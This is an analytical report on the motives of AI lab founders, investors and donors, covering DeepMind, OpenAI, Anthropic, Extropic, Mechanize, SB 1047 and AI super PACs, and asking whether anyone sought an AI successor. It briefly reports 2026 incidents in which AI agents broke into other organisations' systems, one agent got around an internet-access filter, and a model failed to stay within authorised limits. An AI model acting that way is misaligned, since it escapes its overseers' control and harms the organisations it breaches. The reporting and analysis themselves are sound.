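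Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has since funded much work on existential risk, also invested in DeepMind. In a comment on the post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he explained that he had missed the first round but ended up with about 1 percent of the company. Tallinn worried about surviving the singularity, while Thiel wanted it to come sooner.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million. Hassabis had cash and a plan to pay for research by designing games, so he didn't have to sell. But Google could offer far more computing power, and games probably would not have covered DeepMind's later costs, since it lost £282 million in 2017 alone.

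Before the sale, the two companies signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement". One anonymous source told Hodson that it gave an Ethics Board control of any AGI that DeepMind created, and another said that all three DeepMind founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions. If the sources were right, Hassabis used his bargaining power to settle which people would control AGI. Someone who wanted AGI to be free of human control would have had no reason to ask for such a board.

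Hassabis still uses the language of those early conferences. In June 2026 he told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that in ten years people would realise they had been standing in "the foothills of the singularity". But in the same conversation he worried about a race to the bottom among laboratories and asked for regulation that could keep up with the technology.

### OpenAI as a counterweight to Google

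On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he thought almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. He suggested that it would therefore be "good for someone other than Google to do it first," and proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit holding the technology on the world's behalf. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Each side in the lawsuit chose emails that helped its case, but the founders had written them years before the suit.

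Altman's reasoning resembles Hans Moravec's in 1978. Moravec also argued that nobody could safely stop, because rivals would carry on, but he concluded that people should welcome the machines as heirs, whereas Altman concluded that they should choose the builder carefully. In June Altman proposed that five people should decide how to use the technology whenever the right use wasn't obvious: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of the largest donors to effective altruist causes.

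In December 2015, three days before the founders announced OpenAI, Musk drafted a description of the AI they wanted. It would be "an extension of all individual human wills" and would develop towards the future that humanity as a whole desired. Altman shortened the draft but kept the reference to human wills. The founders had also planned to require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. The description was partly advertising, since Musk told Altman that the point of the announcement was to attract talent. Even so, a founder who hoped for an AI successor would be unlikely to describe AI as an extension of people's wills.

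At the trial in 2026, Musk traced OpenAI to his quarrel with Larry Page, as Roytburg reported. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he had asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and answered, "An open-source non-profit." But if the famous argument took place in July 2015, Altman had proposed the laboratory about two months earlier. Musk and Page had probably argued before then, so the quarrel may explain why Musk was interested, but it is a poor explanation of why Altman made the proposal.

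Fear of Google's lead appears throughout the emails. Musk testified that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent in AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In February 2016 he wrote to Greg Brockman, another founder, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and had a "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. He had insisted on announcing a $1 billion funding commitment because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he contributed $38 million himself, less than 4 percent of the $1 billion.

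Arguments about existential risk also reached the founders directly. In January 2016 someone warned Musk that giving away AI research might make the world more dangerous, and sent him a post on the subject from Scott Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex. The post discussed a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves so suddenly that whoever has the most computers could leap ahead with an unsafe system. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that it would make sense to become less open as AGI got closer, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now because it helped with recruitment, and Musk agreed.

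Sutskever's reply is unusually clear evidence that an idea about AI risk affected a laboratory's plans. But secrecy also protects a company from competitors, so OpenAI might have become less open even without the idea of a hard takeoff.

### The quarrel over an "AGI dictatorship"

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders badly needed money. Sutskever wanted to expand from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, which he thought would cost up to $12 million to buy and another $5 to $6 million to run over the next year. He believed AGI would eventually take less than $10 billion of hardware, but no charity was likely to raise that much. The founders therefore discussed turning OpenAI into a company or attaching a company to it.

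OpenAI's founders could not agree on who would run it. By Brockman's account at the time, Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own between 50 and 60 percent. On 20 September, Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman, on behalf of himself and Brockman, that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and "avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk feared that Hassabis might create one, and Sutskever said it would be a bad idea to respond with a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough.

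In the letter, Sutskever also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. He and Brockman admitted that they had let the idea of a financial return in two or three years drive their own decisions, which was why they hadn't objected to Musk's control sooner. Their admission suggests that the founders' philosophy alone doesn't explain OpenAI's structure.

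In January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was heading for "certain failure relative to Google". He favoured attaching it to his company Tesla, which could pay for the research. Brockman preferred to expand OpenAI and keep what he called the moral high ground, partly by working harder on safety, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." Musk left the board in February. In its court filing, OpenAI (2025) says that its other founders had refused his demands for control. The emails largely support this account, but they also suggest that he sincerely doubted OpenAI could compete.

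OpenAI set up its profit-making arm in 2019, and Musk sued in 2024. He wanted $150 billion for a charitable trust and an end to the for-profit structure, Fortune (2026) reported. After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took two hours to find that he had filed too late. On 18 May 2026 the judge accepted their advisory verdict and dismissed his claims. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* notes that this ground was procedural. The court therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its original purpose, and the trial documents are more useful on that question than the verdict.

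In his 2026 testimony, Musk came close to accepting an AI successor. He compared advanced AI to a "very smart child" that its parents can't control once it grows up, though they can give it good values such as honesty. Moravec and Richard Sutton use the same family metaphor, which suggests that people are unlikely to stay in charge. But Musk used it to explain why he had worried about AI, and the 2015 emails contain nothing like it.

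### Anthropic and the altruists' money

Effective altruists tried to influence OpenAI with money before they financed its rival. During the 2017 quarrel, Musk's adviser Shivon Zilis reported that "Holden" was annoyed by the plan for a for-profit company and might offer a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. She almost certainly meant Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave away much of Moskovitz's fortune. Altman mentioned $100 million, though Karnofsky hadn't firmly committed to anything. OpenAI stayed a nonprofit for the time being, but Musk's refusal to continue on the new terms is enough to explain that without the possible donation.

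Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. The usual account is that they left because they thought OpenAI was becoming too commercial and not taking safety seriously enough. This account fits what they did next, but far fewer documents have come out about the split than about OpenAI's founding. Disagreements over who should lead, or the attraction of running their own company, could also have played a part.

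The early investors are better documented:

| Round | Total | Led by | Other investors included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A, 2021 | $124 million | Jaan Tallinn | Dustin Moskovitz, James McClave, Eric Schmidt, the Center for Emerging Risk Research |
| Series B, 2022 | $580 million | Sam Bankman-Fried | Caroline Ellison, Nishad Singh, McClave, Tallinn, the Center for Emerging Risk Research |

Anthropic announced the first round itself, and the EA Forum, the main website for discussion among effective altruists, lists the investors in both. Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was one of effective altruism's most prominent donors until FTX collapsed in November 2022. Ellison and Singh were his senior colleagues. His round accounts for 82 percent of the $704 million, but the totals include other people's money, so he put in less than his round's total.

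The list of Anthropic's 2021 investors would be hard to explain without effective altruism. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz were already spending heavily to reduce existential risk, and the company had no product. But Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, wasn't known as an effective altruist, and any of the investors could reasonably also have expected a profit.

Anthropic said it would use its first $124 million in funding to make large models more reliable, develop ways of understanding what happens inside them, and build human feedback more closely into their training and use. These are methods of keeping AI under human direction, so its stated plan was close to the opposite of AI succession.

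Greaves and MacAskill estimated the value of spending on safety work that makes AI less dangerous. An investment in a laboratory also pays for more capable models and adds another competitor to the race, so it may not reduce the danger overall. An effective altruist might answer that the race would have happened anyway and needed at least one careful competitor. Altman made a very similar argument when he wrote to Musk in May 2015.

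### Why OpenAI's board fired Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. In OpenAI's announcement (2023), the board said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but it gave no examples. Other people soon offered their own explanations. Axios published *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing* (2023) the next day, and *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* (2023) described "doomers and boomers" fighting over AI. Quillette's *To Accelerate or Decelerate AI* (2023) summarised the "more lurid accounts", in which the effective altruists had used a 4–2 majority to vote the accelerationists out.

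The story had some basis. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reported that two of the directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had worked in the effective altruism movement. A post on the movement's own forum, *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, added that McCauley was on the board of EV UK, one of its main charities. But Toner and McCauley were only two of six directors, so they needed the votes of Sutskever and of Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, to dismiss Altman. D'Angelo then stayed on the new board that declared its full confidence in Altman, which would be surprising if he had voted to remove him out of fear that AI would cause a catastrophe.

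Sutskever had sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo that opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Questioned by Musk's lawyer in October 2025, Sutskever confirmed that this had been his view at the time, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time of the memo, similarly testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, Khaleej Times reported in *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

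In October 2023, the month before Altman's dismissal, Toner co-published a paper that presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's. She said in 2024 that Altman was furious and began lying to other directors to get her removed, when the board was already discussing his position (Fortune, 2024). She said that after years of similar behavior, the four directors who dismissed him had concluded that they couldn't believe what he told them.

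The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the affair for a committee of the new board, reading more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm found that the old board had acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new directors had an interest in that finding because they wanted to keep him. The finding about trust is more reliable because it agrees with the old board's announcement and with what Sutskever, Murati and Toner have said.

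But some of the people who dismissed Altman dispute that safety was irrelevant. Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) recounts a public argument about this between new and former directors in May 2024. In a deposition that the jury saw in 2026, McCauley listed the board's complaints as resistance to oversight, lies and the worries of senior staff. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she also described growing doubts that the nonprofit could still supervise the business, just as the stakes for safety were about to rise.

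These accounts are compatible. A board that exists to keep AGI safe depends on its chief executive for information, so a director who takes the danger seriously will find it harder to forgive being misled. Toner's and McCauley's beliefs about AI probably made them less willing to give Altman another chance, even though the actual complaint was about his honesty. In *OpenAI #12*, Mowshowitz, who thinks Altman deserved to lose his job, also rejected safety and effective altruism as the explanation for the struggle, except as part of Altman's own motives.

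The best remaining evidence for the popular story is that the board discussed a merger with Anthropic after dismissing Altman. Sutskever testified that the other directors were much keener on it than he was, and named Toner as the person who suggested it. Marketing AI Institute reported that Toner publicly denied both points. The talks soon collapsed. Even if Sutskever remembered correctly, a board that needed a new chief executive might well approach a competitor run by OpenAI's former head of research.

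The board's defeat may have affected OpenAI's later decisions more than the directors' philosophy did. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, testified that the replacement directors lacked the safety experience of those who had left. In 2024 the company told her it was dissolving her team and the "Superalignment" team, whose job was to keep future AI under human control. She thought OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without such work. She also said the company was moving from research to commercial products, and that shift is enough to explain the closures.

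Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of OpenAI's best model, without a safety review, and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. If he did, the likely reasons are haste and competition, since nobody expected that model to take control from humans.

### Pledges and pauses in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it should have in place as its models become more dangerous. It had previously promised to pause development if those safeguards weren't ready. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported that Anthropic had dropped this promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

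If Anthropic is six months ahead of everyone else, it can stop for three months to fix a safeguard and still be ahead when it resumes. If a careless rival has already caught up, the same pause puts the rival three months ahead, and the world gets the dangerous model anyway. This is a respectable argument for making a pause conditional on having a lead. But laboratories are most tempted to neglect safety when the race is close, which is when the new policy lets Anthropic continue. And if every laboratory reasons this way, none will stop unless it is clearly ahead.

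The revised policy also suits Anthropic commercially, because a company that pauses loses customers. Either sincere fear of a careless rival or concern for revenue alone could explain the policy, and neither motive requires wanting an AI successor.

Both leading laboratories paused some work that summer after their own agents broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. At the end of August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted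 outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Anthropic had given up its promise to pause and then partly paused anyway, probably because the danger had become concrete. Under a general pledge, a company must stop because something might go wrong, but by August other companies had already suffered break-ins.

The laboratories intervened after the agents escaped, whereas a committed successionist might have seen the escapes as early signs of independence and left the agents alone. This is only modest evidence of what the laboratories' leaders value, because any company whose software breaks into other people's computers has to worry about lawsuits, regulators and customers.

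Employees had already raised the question of speed in July, in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed putting independent evaluators inside the laboratories, then coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and finally cooperating globally. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to evaluators, and that Musk posted "Dario is right".

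Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, whose presence alone doesn't slow development. Amodei left the slowing to agreements with rivals and governments, which is consistent with the February policy. A sceptic could call this a convenient way to support a slowdown without having one. A more charitable reader could say that he had concluded, like the founders of OpenAI in 2015, that no laboratory can stop the others by stopping itself. Daniel Faggella, who hopes for a worthy AI successor, could also support a slower pace.

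OpenAI's next pause went further. On 20 September, an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI then said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press connected the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. At the end of the month, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI held the model back despite strong commercial reasons to release it.

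### Looking for a decision in favour of a successor

None of the emails, memos, testimony or announcements about these decisions shows anyone designing, training or releasing a system because they wanted an AI successor. This absence is most informative for OpenAI's early years, because its founders wrote to one another very frankly. Musk, for example, said that Microsoft's proposed terms made him feel nauseous, and Sutskever and Brockman questioned their partners' hidden motives at length. If they had suspected a partner of wanting machines to replace people, they would have had good reason to bring it up.

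Google's purchase of DeepMind has left a thin public record, so it is hard to tell whether a belief in AI successors influenced it. Page is the founder most likely to have acted on such a belief. Hodson reports that Page's father studied neural networks in the 1960s, and that Page said early in his career that he had built Google solely to found an AI company. He may well have hoped that DeepMind would help bring about the free digital minds he defended to Musk. But a search company had obvious commercial reasons to want the world's best machine-learning team, and Google reportedly accepted an Ethics Board that would limit its own control over AGI without giving the AGI any control. Page's emails from 2013 could settle the matter if they were released.

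## Investment and political money

Investing in Guillaume Verdon's company, Extropic, is the closest thing to investing in effective accelerationism itself. On 4 December, days after Forbes had identified Verdon as the founder of e/acc, Extropic (2023) announced that it had raised $14.1 million in a round led by Kindred Ventures. Garry Tan and Balaji Srinivasan invested as individuals, as did the heads of two AI companies, Aidan Gomez of Cohere and Aravind Srinivas of Perplexity. The announcement doesn't give their reasons or the amount each of them invested.

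Some of Extropic's language is accelerationist. The heading "Extropic assembles itself from the future" echoes Nick Land's description of an artificial intelligence that invades from the future and builds itself from its enemy's resources, although Extropic mentions no enemy. The rest is a pitch for cheaper computing, in which Extropic argues that demand for AI is becoming insatiable and that efficient chips would save the world from having to produce vastly more energy. Gomez and Srinivas run companies that need a great deal of computing, so they had a business reason to invest whether or not they knew Land's work.

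### What Extropic's chips do

Engineers normally spend energy on suppressing the random noise in a computer's circuits. Extropic uses the noise. Its basic component, the p-bit, flickers between +1 and −1, and a programmer sets how strongly its neighbours pull it one way or the other. The probability that it lands on +1 is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2(h + ΣJs)))

Here h is the p-bit's own bias, s is the state of a neighbour, J is the strength of that connection, and the sum runs over all the neighbours. If a p-bit has no bias and two neighbours, both at +1 with connections of strength 0.5, it lands on +1 about 88 percent of the time. If the neighbours disagree, it is equally likely to land on +1 or -1. After many rounds, some patterns appear across the chip much more often than others. Training adjusts the connections until the common patterns resemble, say, pictures of shoes. A conventional AI chip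 can also produce such random patterns, but only by doing a lot of arithmetic.

Extropic says in *From One to One Billion* (2026) that it has shipped dozens of desktop machines built around its first small chip. It has finished designing a much larger chip, the Z1, with 269,568 p-bits and a power draw of less than a watt, and expects to give early customers access in 2027. It claims that for the right jobs the technology could be up to 10,000 times as energy-efficient as the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most AI.

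Nobody has shown that saving on a finished machine. *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (Amico, Jelinčič and colleagues, 2026), an Extropic paper that Verdon co-wrote, reports demonstrations run entirely in software and energy figures taken from simulations. In one demonstration, a program had to choose 30 places to measure to map a hidden landscape. Over 24 landscapes, its average error was 0.259, compared with 0.260 for an exact calculation and 0.305 for measuring at random. This is good evidence that the method can work, but the test did not measure electricity use, and Amico and colleagues warn against treating the demonstrations as proof of the hardware's efficiency.

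Other researchers have sometimes overlooked this difference. *Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* (2026) credits Extropic with building hardware that achieved the 10,000-fold gain on a standard set of small clothing images. *Generative Models on Analog Hardware with Dynamics* (2026) reports that its own competing system made better images than Extropic's model with the same number of parameters, though researchers tend to find that their own systems perform better.

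The largest sum on offer to Extropic comes from the US government. On 29 July 2026 the Commerce Department signed letters of intent with seven companies for $874 million, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*. Under its non-binding letter, Extropic could receive up to $75 million, over five times what it raised in 2023, and the department would take a minority stake. Extropic (2026) justified the deal by the limits of the power grid, the benefits of making chips in American factories and the need to "return the United States to compute dominance". Officials who choose which companies deserve public money are the sort of central planners that Verdon's *Notes* warned against, although a small stake would give them little control.

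Investors have also backed this kind of chip at a company without ties to e/acc. According to ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, Extropic's rival Normal Computing has raised more than $85 million, and Samsung's investment fund led its latest round. The new investors included a climate-focused firm co-founded by the Democratic donor Tom Steyer. Verdon's philosophy may have helped him find his first backers, but Normal Computing has raised more private money for the same idea than Extropic did in 2023.

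### Mechanize and the end of work

Matthew Barnett, who had argued that an unaligned AI might be no worse for total well-being than an aligned one, founded Mechanize in April 2025 with Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil. They want to automate all work as soon as possible. *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) puts the world's annual wages at about $60 trillion and says full automation could bring "vast abundance" and much higher living standards. Their backers include Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who pressed Richard Sutton on what kind of successor humanity would get. Mechanize names its investors but not the amounts they invested.

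Mechanize's product is much narrower than its ambition. The company builds simulated workplaces and sells them to AI laboratories, starting with software engineering. An AI agent in one of these simulations might have to fix a bug in a program, and the simulation rewards it if the program then works. After enough attempts, the agent gets better at the job.

According to Fortune, Besiroglu said wages could rise because people would be more valuable in "complementary roles that AI cannot perform". This is plausible while AI can do only part of the work, but if Mechanize succeeds completely, there won't be any such roles. He added that people also live on rents, dividends and welfare payments. That would be fine for landlords and shareholders, but everyone else would depend on what governments chose to pay them. When asked whether automating all labour was ethical, Barnett said that a much richer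 society would outweigh the lost jobs. Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* also covers this exchange.

This argument is about human prosperity and doesn't call for AI to take charge. It could still be hard to have one without the other, since people who do no necessary work can't go on strike and would have less power over whoever or whatever did it. But investors needn't think that far ahead to see a reason to invest, because a company that captured a thousandth of one percent of the world's wages would take in $600 million a year.

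Bespoke Labs, which makes the same kind of training environment and says it wants to make AI agents reliable, raised $40 million in July 2026. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) lists two venture firms and insiders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the investors. These environments evidently have a market whether or not the seller wants to end human employment.

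### Does Andreessen Horowitz invest differently?

Andreessen Horowitz's AI investments mostly resemble those of firms without a manifesto, which suggests that techno-optimism doesn't guide its money. It has invested in OpenAI, in Elon Musk's xAI and in Safe Superintelligence, the company Ilya Sutskever founded after he left OpenAI. Sequoia Capital, an older venture firm that professes no such philosophy, has invested in all three as well. Both firms joined xAI's $6 billion round in May 2024 and Safe Superintelligence's $1 billion round that September. Sutskever promised to release nothing until he had built a safe superintelligence. Confidence in his ability would explain funding that plan better than a belief that caution causes deaths.

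Extropic and Mechanize do not name Andreessen Horowitz among their investors, even though Andreessen listed Verdon's pseudonym among his patron saints. Extropic's list ends with "several others", so the firm may hold a small stake in it.

Andreessen Horowitz stands out for its support of openly released models, which anyone can download and alter. In December 2023 it led a round of about $415 million in Mistral, a French laboratory known for such models. Open models spread AI quickly and are nearly impossible to recall, so they should appeal to accelerationists. But the firm also has a financial reason to support them, because it owns stakes in many start-ups, and start-ups save money by building on free models. Its political spending distinguishes it from other investors much more clearly than anything in its portfolio.

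### Longtermist money in Washington

Longtermist donors funded AI policy work years before the accelerationists organised. The largest was Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky took a seat on the board as part of the arrangement. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, where Helen Toner later worked. It said it made such grants because advanced AI might cause a global catastrophe and few other donors were trying to prevent one.

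In 2020 Jaan Tallinn promised to give away each year at least the value of 20,000 ether, Ethereum's currency, at that year's lowest price. For 2023 the minimum was $23.8 million, and he reported funding $44 million of grants, largely to reduce existential risk.

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was financing the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. In December he reported that the RAND Corporation, a think tank, had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. Critics objected that a few billionaires were drawing officials' attention to speculative disasters and away from present harms such as biased software. They also suspected that strict rules would protect large laboratories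 from smaller competitors, and Moskovitz had invested in one large laboratory, Anthropic.

The conflict of interest deserves the criticism, and so does letting a donor with a stake in the law pay people who help write it. Congress is short of technical staff, which makes a free expert hard to refuse. It is less clear that the money produced results. Congress passed no general law on AI safety, and Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Whatever influence the donors had, they used it to ask for more human control over AI, which is the opposite of what supporters of AI succession want.

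### California's SB 1047

The two sides first fought openly over a California bill, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. One sponsor was the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research group to which Open Philanthropy had given about $9 million. In its final form, the bill applied to models that took more than $100 million and more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the model down. The state could have sued them if a model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for instance through an attack on the power grid.

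Andreessen Horowitz, Tan's Y Combinator and OpenAI opposed the bill. The two investors argued that it would hurt start-ups and openly released models. Y Combinator also argued, in a letter it organised, that responsibility should fall on people who misuse AI rather than on those who develop it. OpenAI said the federal government should make the rules, and that a state law might drive engineers out of California. After winning amendments, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

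A company spending $5 million on its own model would have been far below the threshold, which weakened the complaint about start-ups. The stronger argument was that start-ups relying on free models from a large company such as Meta would suffer if it stopped giving them away for fear of lawsuits.

The shutdown requirement was the part of the bill closest to the question of AI succession. Sutton had asked whether a parent would want a button to switch off a misbehaving child, and the bill required such a button for AI. Its leading opponents made the practical objection that nobody can switch off a copy that a stranger has downloaded. They didn't claim that an AI had any right to stay on. Musk supported the bill, though he later sounded relaxed about humans being a bootloader for AI.

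Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that it singled out the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

### Trump, the states and the White House accord

Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024. On their podcast they complained about a proposed tax on unrealised gains, the government's treatment of cryptocurrency and Biden's approach to AI. After the election Andreessen said he was spending about half his time at Mar-a-Lago, helping with policy. Sriram Krishnan, until recently a partner at their firm, became a White House adviser on AI under the investor David Sacks.

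The Trump administration gave the accelerationists much of what they wanted, but its language put humans first, unlike that of the successionists. Trump's January 2025 order replacing Biden's policy called for American dominance in AI to promote "human flourishing", the economy and national security. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety wouldn't win the AI future and that AI would never replace human beings.

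The administration and its allies then tried to block state AI laws. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI in May 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Supporters said that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down while China caught up. Opponents in both parties answered that Congress had no national rules to replace them, so a ban would leave children and consumers less protected. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) reported a November warning from Sacks that a reversal of AI investment could bring on a recession. In December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a team of lawyers to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. An order can't repeal a state law by itself, so this left the matter to the courts.

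By September 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Altman and Amodei were talking about controlling the pace of frontier AI development. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to "self-police" through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

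A careful company could use the auditor to reassure customers, but one that ignored the findings would lose only some reputation. Trump showed his own priority the same day by vowing never to "stifle" AI. Still, internal controls make sense only if people are meant to control the system, and Musk's xAI signed along with the rest.

### The super PACs

Super PACs are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a super PAC that started in August 2025 and copied the cryptocurrency industry's method of supporting friendly candidates and opposing hostile ones in both parties. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) notes that its main committee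 reported only $50.3 million to the election regulator. Nearly all of that came from Andreessen and Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each, and Brockman and his wife, who gave $25 million between them. The rest of the $125 million presumably consisted of pledges and gifts to the network's other arms.

Brad Carson, a former congressman, helped found the main rival, Public First. He had told Faggella's symposium on worthy successors that he wanted AI to stay a tool. Carson therefore knew that some people in the industry hoped for an AI successor, and by December 2025 he was raising money to elect candidates who would regulate AI.

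Voters heard almost nothing about these ideas in Leading the Future's first ads. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes one that praised a Texas Republican as a "Trump conservative" who would promote technology investment and beat China, and didn't mention AI. Another attacked Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that makes AI companies report safety incidents and publish their safeguards. *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (WKAR, 2026) quotes an early ad against Bores that warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation".

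The side that favours regulation was often no more open. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) quotes ads from the two networks. One repeated Trump's promise that a Utah Republican would never let voters down, and another praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies. In statements to reporters, Leading the Future talked about innovation and a single national framework, while Public First talked about guardrails and oversight.

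Ads are poor evidence of what donors privately believe, because their makers write them to win votes, and a promise to hand the future to machines would win very few. They are better evidence of what it takes to win support for the policy. A donor who wants an AI successor and one who wants higher growth can pay for the same ad against state regulation without explaining their different motives.

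Bores lost his primary in June 2026, after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts Public First's spending on his behalf at $15 million, so money alone doesn't explain the result. The attacks had also made him better known. The victory hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. OpenAI's employees protested, Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, and in October the investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again.

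The press widely assumed that a $20 million gift from Anthropic was paying for Public First's campaigns, until Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* revealed that the company had barred the use of that money in federal elections. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that Public First's nonprofit arm had raised $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic. Some of the other donors remain anonymous. Public First may sincerely fear a catastrophe, but Anthropic competes with OpenAI and could gain from rules that it is better prepared to follow.

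By NDTV Profit's count shortly after the November elections, the two networks had done as follows:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

Leading the Future's 85 percent success rate is less impressive than it looks, because many of its candidates held safe seats. It did badly when it took risks. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that its network and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Two of its Republican candidates for the House, in Montana and North Carolina, also lost. Public First's victories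 were more telling. It helped to elect Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, and Scott Wiener, who will be able to propose in Congress what Newsom vetoed in California.

Some winning candidates backed by Leading the Future still supported AI regulation. The group spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then came out in favour of state regulation. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said AI could "destroy our kids".

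It is hard to say how much AI mattered to the results. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good, and Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites polling in which 56 percent called AI and data centres at least a major factor in their choice. But people readily agree that an issue matters when a pollster names it, and surveys before the election had found that voters didn't rank AI among their main concerns. Democrats did well almost everywhere, and much of the anger was about data centres and electricity bills. Among senators, Jon Ossoff of Georgia came closest to addressing the idea of AI successors when he said in his victory speech that tech titans were building bunkers while warning that their AI might cause human extinction. He was accusing them of recklessness, though, rather than of wanting AI to replace humans.

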